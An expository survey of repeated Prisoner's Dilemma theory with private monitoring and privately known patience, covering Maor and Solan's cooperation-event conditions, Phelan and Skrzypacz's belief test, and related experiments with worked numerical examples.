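Ann also has to know Bob's patience to choose q. If she punishes with probability 0.41 and his discount factor is 0.8, cooperating now saves him only 0.89 later, so he always defects. If it is 0.95, he strictly prefers to cooperate and will never punish her. This construction therefore does not work when players don't know each other's patience. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh, Hörner and colleagues studied equilibria in which the same strategies are optimal for all high enough discount factors. In such equilibria,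 players of the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent private signals defect in every round.

### Rules with a few internal states

The other approach keeps beliefs but makes them manageable. A *finite automaton* is a rule with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, or a probability for each of several actions, and the player's action and signal determine the next state. Grim trigger has two states, "cooperate" and "defect", and a player who enters "defect" never leaves it.

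If Bob follows such a rule, his current state determines how he will respond to anything that happens next. George Mailath and Stephen Morris pointed out in 2002 that Ann therefore needs only a probability for each of his states. She doesn't need to consider what he thinks she saw, because his rule turns his signals into actions. Checking whether Bob wants to follow the rule is a separate step, which uses his beliefs about her state.

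But Ann's probabilities still depend on everything she has done and seen, and the number of possible histories grows without limit. In a game from Mailath and Morris, two partners each cooperate or defect, and each then sees a private result, good or bad. Under tit-for-tat, each cooperates after a good result and defects after a bad one. In a draft of *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2008) summed up the literature's answer to whether this was an equilibrium as "no one knows". The published version (Phelan and Skrzypacz 2012) gives a test that settles such questions.

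In their example, a shared project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner's own result matches the project's with probability 0.975. A good result is worth 1, cooperating costs 0.4, and both partners have a discount factor of 0.9. A partner playing tit-for-tat cooperates in one state, called Reward here, and defects in the other, called Punish.

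Suppose Ann is certain that Bob is in Reward, and she cooperates and gets a bad result. When both cooperate, she gets a bad result 12% of the time, and 2.4% of the time she gets a bad result while Bob gets a good one. So the probability that Bob will be in Reward in the next round is 0.024/0.12, or about 0.20.

Phelan and Skrzypacz apply this kind of updating to whole sets of beliefs. Start by allowing Ann any belief in either state. Update every allowed belief for each action she might take and each result she might see, and keep only the range of beliefs that come out. Then repeat with the new ranges:

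| Updates | Probability that Bob is in Reward, if Ann is in Reward | The same, if Ann is in Punish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.921 to 0.972 | 0.035 to 0.203 |
| Limit | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |

With these payoffs, Ann prefers to cooperate if Bob is in Reward with probability at least 0.704. Every belief she can hold in Reward is above this threshold and every belief in Punish is below it, so she always wants to follow tit-for-tat. Only the ends of the two ranges need checking, because the difference between her payoffs from cooperating and defecting changes linearly with her belief. The final ranges resemble a p-evident event in that updating any belief inside them gives another belief inside them, so four comparisons cover histories of every length.

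The limiting ranges describe players who have played for a long time. To test a particular start, Phelan and Skrzypacz begin with the players' initial beliefs and add every belief that updating can produce. They proved that the rules and the start form an equilibrium if and only if no player gains by deviating at the extreme points of the resulting sets. They also proved that if a pair of rules forms an equilibrium with at least one start, it also does so when a lottery draws the players' first states as if the game had already run for a long time.

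Whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium can depend on how play starts. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.357 instead of 0.4, Ann prefers to cooperate when she thinks the probability that Bob is in Reward is above about 0.196. If both partners are certain to start in Reward, that probability is 0.203 after a bad first result, so she would rather cooperate than punish him. The smaller loss from cooperating has therefore broken the equilibrium. A lottery that occasionally starts a partner in Punish can restore it. If Ann initially thinks Bob is in Reward with probability 0.96, a bad result lowers this to 0.185, and she is willing to punish. But if each result is wrong 4% of the time and cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, tit-for-tat fails from every start.

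The test can also show which punishments are fragile. Phelan and Skrzypacz consider two firms that usually share five customers, each of whom picks the cheaper firm with probability 0.95. A firm starts a price war if it gets all five customers or none. When production is costly, one-round price wars can support high prices even if the number of customers differs from five 4% of the time. When production is free, a one-round war is too mild a punishment. Wars of two or more rounds are severe enough, but they work only if the chance of a number other than five is below four in a billion. The firms have to agree on which round of the war they are in, and after some unlikely histories, a firm in its second round thinks there is about a 50% chance that its rival has already returned to the high price.

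Long memories are a problem more generally. *Recall and private monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2015) studies equilibria in which every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. If the players can get from any combination of states to any other in some fixed number of rounds, a rule with D states can be part of such an equilibrium only if it depends on no more than the last D − 1 rounds. Tit-for-tat has two states and depends on one round, so it meets this condition. Grim trigger can never return from defection to cooperation, so the theorem does not cover it, but a related argument rules it out. After enough good signals, Ann's beliefs are almost the same whether or not she saw a bad signal long ago, yet grim trigger requires her to defect if she did and cooperate if she did not.

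The test applies only to rules that have already been proposed and have finitely many states. It does not find the rule that supports the most cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, instead derived a general limit on how strong the players' incentives can be. The limit depends on the players' patience, the precision of their signals and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium.

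## Hidden patience in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: from an endless list to three conditions, 2008 to 2015

Suppose Ann and Bob see each other's moves perfectly and hide only their discount factors. Whether they cooperate then depends on the endless list of beliefs about each other's patience. Maor and Solan proved that, for one simple kind of plan, a short test of each type can replace this list. A first version of the result appeared in Maor's 2010 master's thesis, which Solan supervised, and the two published it in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 2015.

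### A fixed plan and any beliefs

Maor and Solan describe *Communicating Trustworthiness*, an unpublished 2008 paper by Blonski and Probst, as the closest earlier work. Its two players don't know each other's discount factors either, but they play a game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma that has several levels of trust, so they can start cautiously and increase their trust over time. Blonski and Probst kept the players' beliefs simple and looked for the most efficient equilibria. Maor and Solan instead took a simple plan, allowed any beliefs, and asked which beliefs make the plan an equilibrium.

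In their model, each player learns his own type, including his discount factor λ, before the first round, and then either follows grim trigger or always defects. Let K₁ be the set of states in which Ann follows grim trigger and K₂ the set in which Bob does. Each player must know whether the true state is in his own set, since his choice depends on it. K₁ and K₂ are a pair of *cooperation events* if these plans form a Bayesian equilibrium.

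In states that belong to both sets, Ann and Bob cooperate forever. In a state that belongs only to K₁, Ann cooperates once, gets 0, and both defect from then on. Each player therefore learns the other's plan in the first round and learns nothing more from later rounds. The threat behind grim trigger is also credible, because once punishment starts both players always defect, and neither can gain by cooperating alone.

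If both players' patience is common knowledge, Ann and Bob must cooperate in the same states, because neither would cooperate while knowing that the other will defect. These states can be any set in which both are patient. With private information, Ann can't match her set to Bob's and has to rely on the probability that he will cooperate.

### The theorem

(K₁, K₂) is a pair of cooperation events exactly when three conditions hold for each player:

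- (a) Whenever he cooperates, his discount factor is at least 1/3.
- (b) Whenever he cooperates, he assigns a probability of at least f to the other's cooperation event.
- (c) Whenever he does not cooperate, he assigns that event a probability of at most f.

The required probability depends on his own discount factor:

f = (1−λ)/(2λ).

To see where f comes from, take a type of Ann with discount factor λ who thinks Bob will follow grim trigger with probability q. Four streams of payoffs are possible:

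| | Bob follows grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann follows grim trigger** | 3/(1−λ) | λ/(1−λ) |
| **Ann always defects** | 4 + λ/(1−λ) | 1/(1−λ) |

Grim trigger is at least as good for her as defecting if

3q/(1−λ) + (1−q)λ/(1−λ) ≥ q(4 + λ/(1−λ)) + (1−q)/(1−λ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−λ gives

3q + (1−q)λ ≥ q(4−3λ) + (1−q).

Expanding both sides gives

3q + λ − λq ≥ 3q − 3λq + 1.

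The two 3q terms cancel, leaving 2λq ≥ 1−λ, or q ≥ (1−λ)/(2λ), which is condition (b). A type who is supposed to defect needs the opposite inequality, which is condition (c). A type at exactly f is indifferent, so the plan may assign her either course.

This compares only two courses of action, and the proof also has to deal with the others. A cooperating type could wait and defect in a later round, but if that were profitable, defecting in the first round would be more profitable because she would get the same gain earlier. A defecting type could cooperate once to find out what Bob is doing and then cheat him in round two. If Bob follows grim trigger, she gets 3 + 4λ + λ²/(1−λ), which is 3λ − 1 more than she gets by defecting at once. She therefore loses by waiting if her λ is below 1/3, and if she is more patient than that, she does at least as well by continuing to cooperate.

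### The price of trying

The formula follows from comparing Ann's first-round loss with her possible later gain. Cooperating in the first round lowers her payoff by 1 whatever Bob does. If Bob is cooperating too, she gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round, a gain worth 2λ/(1−λ) to her now. She should cooperate if q times this gain is at least 1, so f is 1 divided by the gain.

| Discount factor λ | Value of the prize | Required probability f |
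|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/5 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 9/10 | 18 | 1/18 |

The immediate loss from cooperating is the same for every player. The possible gain comes later, so it is worth more to a patient player, who will accept a lower chance of getting it. With λ = 3/4, Ann cooperates even if she thinks Bob will defect with probability 5/6.

At λ = 1/4, the potential gain is smaller than the sacrifice needed to obtain it, so even certainty about Bob would not be enough. The required probability would be 3/2, which is impossible, so any type who satisfies (b) also satisfies (a), and impatient types always satisfy (c). Condition (a) is therefore redundant, though it usefully separates a player's own patience from his beliefs about the other player.

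Experimenters use the same threshold for a different purpose. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, by Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, gives a general formula for the belief at which grim trigger and always defecting have the same expected payoff. With the payoffs used here, the formula reduces to f. In their setting, everybody knows how much the future counts, and a player is unsure only about which strategy the other will choose.

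Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play dozens of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each. After every round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, and the chance of continuing plays the part of the discount factor. The students got 25 points each if both defected. A lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. The experimenters varied the chance of another round and the payoff from mutual cooperation:

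| Chance of another round | Payoff if both cooperate | Required probability | Students cooperating in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | above 1 | 10% |

Cooperation falls almost steadily as the required probability rises. Most of the cooperating students seem to have followed tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger, but the threshold is the same because both strategies earn the same against a cooperator and against someone who always defects. So the students responded to roughly the trade-off that f describes. The experiment does not test the theorem, though, because nobody's patience was hidden and the students had no reason to worry about each other's beliefs about it.

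### Where the chain has gone

The three conditions for each player are not much easier to satisfy than the infinite list, because condition (b) still contains that list.

Suppose Ann is in K₁. By (b), she thinks it likely enough that Bob is in K₂. Bob is patient whenever he is in K₂, so she also thinks it likely enough that he is patient. Bob also satisfies (b) throughout K₂, so Ann thinks it likely enough that he thinks it likely enough that she is in K₁, and hence that she is patient. Each repetition of this argument gives another order of belief. Monderer and Samet's p-evident events work the same way.

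Under the theorem, Ann therefore still needs suitable beliefs at every order. The theorem also doesn't construct the events K₁ and K₂, and working them out is circular because K₂ depends on how likely Bob thinks K₁ is, while K₁ depends on how likely Ann thinks K₂ is. Maor and Solan's conditions let one check whether a proposed pair of events fits together, and Maor and Solan also give a procedure for finding the largest pair.

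In the 2010 thesis, Maor and Solan set out the argument that infinitely many conditions must hold, one for each level of belief, and then wrote "We show that this is *not* the case". In the later paper, they wrote that, "not surprisingly", two conditions can summarize the infinite list of requirements, and that a third makes them sufficient. The later wording is more careful, because every order of belief still has to be right in any equilibrium with cooperation, even though nobody has to check the orders one at a time.

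The test saves an analyst considerable work, because with finitely many types it takes one comparison for each type of each player. In the second table of patient and impatient types, a patient Bob's confidence is 0.3, below the one half he needs, so his event is empty. Ann's event must then be empty too, and the analyst doesn't need to trace her reasoning about what Bob believes.

The theorem also holds with infinitely many types, and the players' beliefs need not come from a common prior.

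### Three levels of patience

In the tables with two types, all patient players were equally patient, so a single required probability was enough. Maor and Solan's examples have three types for each player, with discount factors of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The corresponding required probabilities are 3/2, 1/2 and 1/6.

In the first example, each player thinks the other is equally likely to be any of the three types, whatever his own type. Suppose the types with λ = 1/2 and λ = 3/4 cooperate. Each player then expects the other to cooperate with probability 2/3, which is above 1/2 and 1/6, so both types are willing to cooperate. The impatient type defects as always, and the conditions hold.

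Now suppose only the types with λ = 3/4 cooperate, so everyone expects cooperation with probability 1/3. The most patient type needs a probability of only 1/6 and still prefers to cooperate, but the middle type needs 1/2 and prefers to defect. The conditions hold again, so the same beliefs about patience support two different cooperative equilibria, as well as one in which nobody cooperates. In both cooperative equilibria, the middle type correctly predicts what the other player's middle type will do and acts on that prediction.

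The expected payoffs of the three types show how much depends on which equilibrium the players are in:

| Ann's discount factor | Nobody cooperates | Only λ = 3/4 cooperates | λ = 1/2 and λ = 3/4 cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| 3/4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

Every type does best when cooperation is most widespread, including the impatient one, who then has more people to exploit. Maor and Solan suggest that players could talk before the game, or use a mediator, to settle on the equilibrium with the most cooperation. In this example, no type would have a reason to object. In a version of Boczoń and colleagues' game where the cooperation rate after the first round was below 1%, letting players exchange free-form messages beforehand raised it to 80%. However, their players had no hidden patience to lie about.

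The smaller of the two equilibria exists only because the required probability varies with patience. Everyone in it expects cooperation with the same probability, 1/3, and yet some types should cooperate and others should not. If all patient types needed the same probability p, this would be possible only if p were exactly 1/3. Common p-belief, which uses one probability for everybody, can't describe such a case. Maor and Solan therefore replaced it with *f-belief*. A player f-believes an event E at a state ω if

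P_i(E | ω) ≥ f_i(ω),

where f_i(ω) is the probability that his discount factor at ω requires. Condition (b) then states that each player f-believes the other's cooperation event throughout his own.

In the second example the types and discount factors are the same, but the players are optimistic. Each believes that the other is at least as patient as himself:

| Own discount factor | Chance the other has 1/4 | Chance the other has 1/2 | Chance the other has 3/4 |
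|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No common prior that gives every type a positive probability could produce these beliefs. A middle Ann thinks she is quite likely facing the most patient Bob, but this Bob is sure he isn't facing her.

The larger equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because both of the patient types are certain that the other player is patient and will cooperate. The smaller one, in which only the most patient types cooperate, is not. A middle Ann would expect cooperation with probability 2/3, and she needs only 1/2. Grim trigger would give her 4.33 and defecting 4, so she would cooperate too. Checking the remaining combinations shows that the larger equilibrium is the only one with any cooperation.

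Optimism about patience thus removes an equilibrium here without creating a new one. The equilibrium in which everyone defects remains, whatever the players believe about patience.

### Why defectors need a condition

The smaller equilibrium failed in the second example because of condition (c). A type who was supposed to defect wanted to cooperate. The types who were supposed to cooperate were all willing to do so.

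This counts as a failure, even though more cooperation is presumably welcome, because in an equilibrium each player has to predict correctly what every type of the other will do. If the middle types are going to cooperate, a plan in which they defect is a wrong prediction, and the other player may have based his own choice on it. Condition (c) rules out such plans. It matters only for types who are patient enough to cooperate but are supposed to defect, because f is above 1 for everyone else.

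Rationalizability does not place this requirement on predictions, so (c) is unnecessary, as Maor and Solan note. Always defecting is rationalizable for every type under any beliefs about patience. Ann may suspect that Bob will always defect, and Bob may do so because he suspects the same of her. Repeated removal never rules out either suspicion. In the second example, grim trigger is also rationalizable for both patient types. Every choice in the plan where only the most patient types cooperate is therefore rationalizable, though the plan is not an equilibrium.

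The appropriate standard depends on how the players form their expectations. Firms that have watched how others in their trade behave may well predict correctly which types cooperate, and then (c) has to hold. Two strangers with no history have no obvious way to coordinate their predictions, so for them it is safer to rely on (b) alone. When (b) holds, cooperating can be reasonable but isn't guaranteed.

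### Cooperation that starts late

The theorem covers players who decide before the first round whether to follow grim trigger. When the theorem rules out cooperation between such players, a different strategy may still sustain it.

Maor and Solan give an example in which everyone knows that Ann's discount factor is 1/2. Bob's is 1/2 with probability below 1/2, say 0.4, and 1/4 otherwise. Ann will follow grim trigger only if that probability is at least 1/2, so she won't. Then neither will Bob, so the only cooperation events are empty.

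In a modified plan, Ann defects in the first round, while Bob cooperates if he is patient and defects if he is impatient. If Bob cooperated, both play grim trigger from the second round on, ignoring Ann's first-round defection. Otherwise, both always defect.

A patient Bob who sends the signal gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round. This is worth 3 to him, while always defecting would be worth 2. An impatient Bob could send the same signal and then cheat Ann in the second round, but he would get 0, then 4, then 1 in every later round. That is worth only 1.08 to him, while defecting from the start is worth 1.33. The signal therefore shows that Bob is patient, and Ann risks nothing while she waits for it. It works however unlikely Bob is to be patient, and he again gains from sending it only if his discount factor is above 1/3.

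This plan works because only one player's patience is in doubt. Bob can risk moving first because he knows that Ann will respond. Kartal (2018), in *Honest Equilibria in Reputation Games*, studied a broader class of relationships in which one party's patience is private. She proved that these relationships always have equilibria that fully reveal that party's patience and support cooperation without any breach of trust.

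If both players' patience is private, each would like the other to cooperate first. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, compare this to two petrol stations on the same street. Either manager could raise the price and hope the other follows, but a station that raises its price alone loses customers. The paper cites a finding from Quebec that a station charging about two cents a litre more for a few hours can lose 35% to 50% of its sales for the day.

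In their model each player is either patient or impatient, and impatient players always defect. Both players start with the same confidence α that the other is patient, and α is common knowledge. This one number determines the whole belief hierarchy, because Ann thinks Bob's confidence is α, thinks he thinks hers is α, and so on. In Maor and Solan's terms, it is an equilibrium for all patient types to follow grim trigger from the first round whenever α is at least f.

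Harrington and Zhao were interested in slower equilibria, in which a patient player cooperates in each round only with some probability x. A defection before anyone has cooperated does not trigger a punishment, because it may come from a patient player who is waiting. It does lower the other's confidence. After a round in which both defected, α falls to

α(1−x)/(1−αx).

For example, if α is 0.5 and x is 0.2, it falls to 0.44. As soon as one player cooperates, the patient types of both players switch to grim trigger.

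The longer the players have gone without cooperating, the less likely they are to start in the next round. Patient players never stop trying altogether, because x always stays above zero. But x can shrink so fast that two patient players have a positive chance of never cooperating at all. Each player is unsure both whether the other is patient and when the other will start, so after a long wait Ann can't tell whether Bob is impatient or only hoping that she will move first.

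A signal of patience is also less informative if the temptation to defect changes over time. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, consider two firms in a market that switches at random between a state where cheating gains little and one where it gains a lot. Some firms are patient enough to cooperate in the first state but not in the second. When cheating gains little, such a firm behaves exactly like a patient one. If its rival is ready to trust it, it has a reason to keep appearing patient, because it can then cheat when the gain is large. The more strongly firms believe in each other's patience, the more tempting this becomes. Firms can foresee this, so high confidence may delay or prevent full cooperation. Under condition (b), by contrast, greater confidence that the other will cooperate never gives a player less reason to cooperate, because the payoffs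 are the same in every round and a player who finds it worthwhile to cooperate in the first round finds it worthwhile in all the others.

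## Where cooperation is possible: finding the largest set of cooperating types, 2010 to 2026

An analyst can use the three conditions for cooperation events to check a proposed pair of events. To find a pair, Maor and Solan start with every type who might cooperate and remove those who are too doubtful about the other player. The remaining types form the largest pair of cooperation events, so they show how far grim trigger can support cooperation from the first round.

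### Removing the doubtful types

The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with every type of either player whose discount factor λ is at least 1/3.
2. Remove each type who does not f-believe that the other player is in the current set. These are the types who assign that event a probability below f = (1−λ)/(2λ).
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller sets until nobody else drops out.

With finitely many types, this takes at most as many passes as there are patient types. With infinitely many types, it may never end, and the result is then the set of types that no pass removes.

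The result is the largest pair because the procedure never removes a type that belongs to a pair of cooperation events. All the types in such a pair are patient, so they are in the starting sets. Each of Ann's types in the pair f-believes that Bob's type is in his half of it. As long as the procedure has removed none of Bob's half, Ann's type also f-believes that Bob's type is in the current set, so the procedure keeps her type. The same argument applies to Bob's types.

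The types who remain satisfy conditions (a) and (b) by construction. Condition (c) also requires that the types who dropped out are content to defect. Suppose a patient Ann who dropped out had assigned probability greater than f to the types of Bob who remain at the end. Those types were in Bob's set at every pass, so she would have assigned more than f to his set every time, and the procedure would have kept her.

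The result can also be stated in terms of beliefs. Let E be the event that both players are patient. E is *common f-belief* if both players f-believe E, both f-believe that both f-believe E, and so on without end. In the largest pair, a player follows grim trigger exactly when he f-believes that E is common f-belief. He may be wrong, and then he cooperates once with a player who defects. Both players cooperate exactly when E is common f-belief. As with common p-belief, one self-supporting event can replace the infinite chain, and here that event is "both players cooperate".

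In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player is certain that the other's discount factor is high if his own is low, low if his own is high, and in the middle if his own is. The possible discount factors are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4:

| Own discount factor | Certain that the other has | Chance that the other is in the starting set | Required probability | First pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | drops out |
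| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | stays |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 | never in the set |

In the second pass, the middle type is certain of facing another middle type, who is still in the set. The procedure stops there, and only the types with λ = 1/2 cooperate. The most patient type needs the least confidence that the other player will cooperate, but it has none. The impatient type is certain of facing the most patient one, and correctly expects that player to defect.

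Players can hold these beliefs without making any mistakes, because the beliefs follow from a common prior under which the players' discount factors are equally likely to be 3/4 and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, or 1/4 and 3/4. So more patience does not always lead to more cooperation, because a more patient player may have reason to expect the other to be less patient.

### Almost knowing the other's patience

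The procedure can remove many more types when each player knows the other's patience closely but not exactly. Suppose each believes that the other's discount factor lies within ε of his own, with every value in that range equally likely.

The starting set contains everyone with a discount factor of at least 1/3. If Ann's discount factor is just above 1/3, she has to be almost certain that Bob will cooperate, but she thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that his is below 1/3. She therefore drops out of the set, and so does Bob if he is in the same position. Players with slightly higher discount factors now have to worry that the other player is one of the types that just dropped out.

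If the current cutoff is x, an Ann with discount factor λ near x assigns probability (λ + ε − x)/(2ε) to Bob being above it. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives the next cutoff:

λ = x + ε(1/λ − 2).

The last term is positive as long as λ is below 1/2, so the cutoff keeps rising until it gets there.

| Pass | Cutoff with ε = 0.1 | Cutoff with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 |
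| 1 | 0.390 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.351 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.401 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With better information, the cutoff rises more slowly but just as far. All players with discount factors above 1/3 can cooperate only when ε = 0, where the discount factors are common knowledge.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob both have a discount factor of 0.4 and ε is 0.01. Ann is certain that Bob's discount factor is at least 0.39, certain that he is certain that hers is at least 0.38, and so on. Bob has the same beliefs about Ann. They therefore have six orders of certainty that both are patient. Cooperating forever would be worth 5 to each, and always defecting is worth 1.67, yet neither will follow grim trigger from the start.

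Maor and Solan note that any continuous distribution symmetric around a player's own discount factor gives the same result as a uniform one, because a player at the cutoff then thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. One half is exactly the probability she needs when λ is 1/2. If players at the cutoff instead thought the other was more patient with probability r, the cutoff would be 1/(1+2r). With r = 0.75, it would fall to 0.4, so a little general optimism about others' patience would return many of the lost types to the cooperating set.

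A cutoff above 1/2 would fail too. If only types above 0.6 cooperated, an Ann whose type was just below 0.6 would think there was almost a 50% chance that Bob's type was above 0.6. She needs only about a one-third chance to want to cooperate, so she would want to cooperate too, which violates condition (c).

Risk dominance gives the same threshold of 1/2 without any private information. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) develops a related measure of how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by comparing it with always defecting.

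### A third action

The procedure relies on there being only two actions. Maor and Solan show what can go wrong by adding a third, called "exploit" here, which earns a lot from a cooperator but nothing from a defector. Ann's payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Ann defects** | 4 | 1 |
| **Ann exploits** | a | 0 |

Here a is greater than 4. As before, each player either follows grim trigger or always defects, and any departure from cooperation sets off the punishment. Neither plan uses Bob's exploit action, so the payoffs when he exploits can be anything.

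A cooperating player can now get an immediate payoff of a by exploiting, so she has to be more patient. Cooperation requires 3/(1−λ) to be at least a + λ/(1−λ), so λ must be at least (a−3)/(a−1). The required probability f stays the same, because a player who fears that Bob will defect does better by defecting than by exploiting.

The new problem is that a type who is meant to always defect may prefer to exploit in the first round and defect from then on. Compared with defecting straight away, she gains a − 4 if Bob cooperates and loses 1 if he does not, so exploiting is worthwhile if she thinks he will cooperate with probability above 1/(a−3). Condition (c) therefore needs a second function, g, which can be lower than f. The procedure only checks whether the cooperating types are willing to cooperate, so it can end in a plan that the defecting types want to abandon.

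Suppose a is 6, so players need a discount factor of at least 3/5 to cooperate. Each player's discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, so each thinks the other is patient enough with probability 2/5. A type with discount factor 3/5 needs this probability to be only 1/3 to cooperate, and more patient types need less, so the procedure removes none of them. But if Ann is impatient, she expects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from exploiting in the first round and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from defecting. She exploits, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

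Letting fewer types cooperate does not produce an equilibrium, although it leaves fewer people to exploit. If only types above some cutoff x cooperate, the impatient types are content to defect only if 1 − x is at most 1/3, so x must be at least 2/3. But a type just below x then wants to cooperate, because she expects cooperation with probability 1 − x and needs a probability of only about (1−x)/(2x), which is smaller whenever x is above 1/2. Maor and Solan proved that no other pair of events works either, apart from the empty one. No one therefore cooperates in any equilibrium of this kind, even though every patient type would be willing to if the others did.

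A smaller set can work if there are gaps between the types. Let a be 5, so the threshold is 1/2, and let each player's discount factor be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. The procedure keeps both patient types, 1/2 and 3/4, so each player expects cooperation with probability 2/3. The impatient type, 1/4, prefers exploiting, which yields 3.33 in the first round, to defecting, which yields 3.

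If only the types with λ = 3/4 cooperate, the chance of meeting a cooperator falls to 1/3, and exploiting yields 1.67, compared with 2 from defecting. The middle type needs that chance to be at least 1/2 to cooperate, so she is willing to defect. The most patient type needs only 1/6, so she is willing to cooperate. This plan is an equilibrium because no type has a discount factor just below 3/4.

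Using rationalizability instead of equilibrium removes the difficulty, because condition (c) no longer applies. Grim trigger is then rationalizable for every type the procedure keeps, even in games with more actions. Maor and Solan also extend their conditions to more than two players. Each player must then allow for the worst combination of cooperators and defectors among the others, so the conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

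### Letting one player go first

The procedure can also miss cooperation that starts later. In Maor and Solan's signalling example, Bob is patient with probability 0.4. The first pass removes Ann because, with her discount factor of 1/2, she requires that probability to be 1/2. The second removes the patient Bob because no type of Ann is left to cooperate with him.

Yet a patient Bob can show his patience by cooperating alone in the first round, after which both players follow grim trigger. He gets 3 in total, compared with 2 if he always defects. If Bob is patient, Ann gets 4 in the first round and 3 in every later round, a total worth 7. She gets 2 if he is impatient. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4, twice what she would get if nobody ever cooperated.

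The same plan recovers most of the cooperation lost when each player knows the other's discount factor to within ε. Suppose again that both players have discount factors of 0.4. If Bob cooperates alone in the first round and both cooperate from then on, he gets 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is more than 1.67. Ann sees his move before choosing hers, so she doesn't have to wonder whether he doubts her, and the long chain of doubt that ran from 1/3 to 1/2 never starts. She is willing to cooperate in return whenever her discount factor is at least 1/3. Bob is willing to go first if his discount factor is more than about ε above 1/3, because he can then be sure that Ann is patient enough to respond.

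So the largest pair of cooperation events limits only plans in which both players commit before seeing anything. Letting one player go first is difficult, though, because both have to know in advance who it will be, and with discount factors of 0.4 that player gets 2 while the other gets 6.

### When strong trust delays cooperation

A cooperative first move is less convincing if an unreliable player can profit from it. Parilina and Tampieri (2018), in *A Prisoners' Dilemma with Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, an earlier version of their model of faked patience, give an example with these payoffs:

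| | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good round** | 11.3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| **Bad round** | 11 | 16 | 3 | 10 |

A good round follows a good one with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Cooperation in good rounds alone requires a discount factor of about 0.12, while cooperation in every round requires 0.71. Patient players have a discount factor of 0.9. Mildly patient players have one of 0.7, so they will cooperate in good rounds but not in bad ones. Impatient players never cooperate.

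Suppose the game starts with a good round, and the players try to learn each other's types quickly. In the first round, patient and mildly patient players cooperate, which reveals any impatient player. In the second round, only patient players cooperate, which reveals any mildly patient player. From then on, two patient players cooperate in every round. If neither player is impatient but at least one is mildly patient, they cooperate only in good rounds.

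If the second round is also good, a mildly patient player can keep pretending to be patient by cooperating again. Against a patient player, she gives up 0.7 now but gains about 0.99 in present value, because she will be able to cheat in the first bad round. Against another mildly patient player, who defects in the second round, she loses 2. So pretending is better for her if the other player is more than about 6.8 times as likely to be patient as mildly patient.

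A patient player will risk cooperating in the second round only if the other player is at least 4.5 times as likely to be patient as mildly patient. Quick identification works when 50% of players are patient and 10% mildly patient, but fails when 80% are patient and 10% mildly patient, because the higher trust makes it worthwhile for the mildly patient to keep pretending. If they pretend for as long as good rounds continue, nobody can tell them apart from patient players until the first bad round, which comes after five good rounds on average.

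Part of this result depends on Parilina and Tampieri's rule that patient players cooperate in bad rounds only if they are certain that the other player is patient. Condition (b) requires only a high enough probability that the other is patient. With the payoffs above, a patient player in a bad round would gain by cooperating even if she were only 30% sure that the other was patient, provided that patient players cooperated in bad rounds and any defection ended cooperation for good. Without the rule, patient players could accept a small risk of being cheated. The temptation to pretend would remain, but it need not delay cooperation.

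### Private exit times

A player's patience can also depend on a privately known departure date. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studied two partners who each privately know when they will leave. The game ends when either one leaves. Each stays from one round to the next with probability δ, and neither discounts the future in any other way.

If the last round were common knowledge, the partners would never cooperate, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. If Ann instead knows only her own exit time, and Bob's is independent of it, she will defect in her own last round. But she still has a reason to cooperate in the round before, because if she does, Bob will cooperate in her last round, provided he is staying longer than she is. The probability that he is staying longer is δ². With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers her payoff by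 1 and Bob's cooperation raises it by 3, so she cooperates if δ² is at least 1/3. The threshold is the same for players who know nothing about when the game will end.

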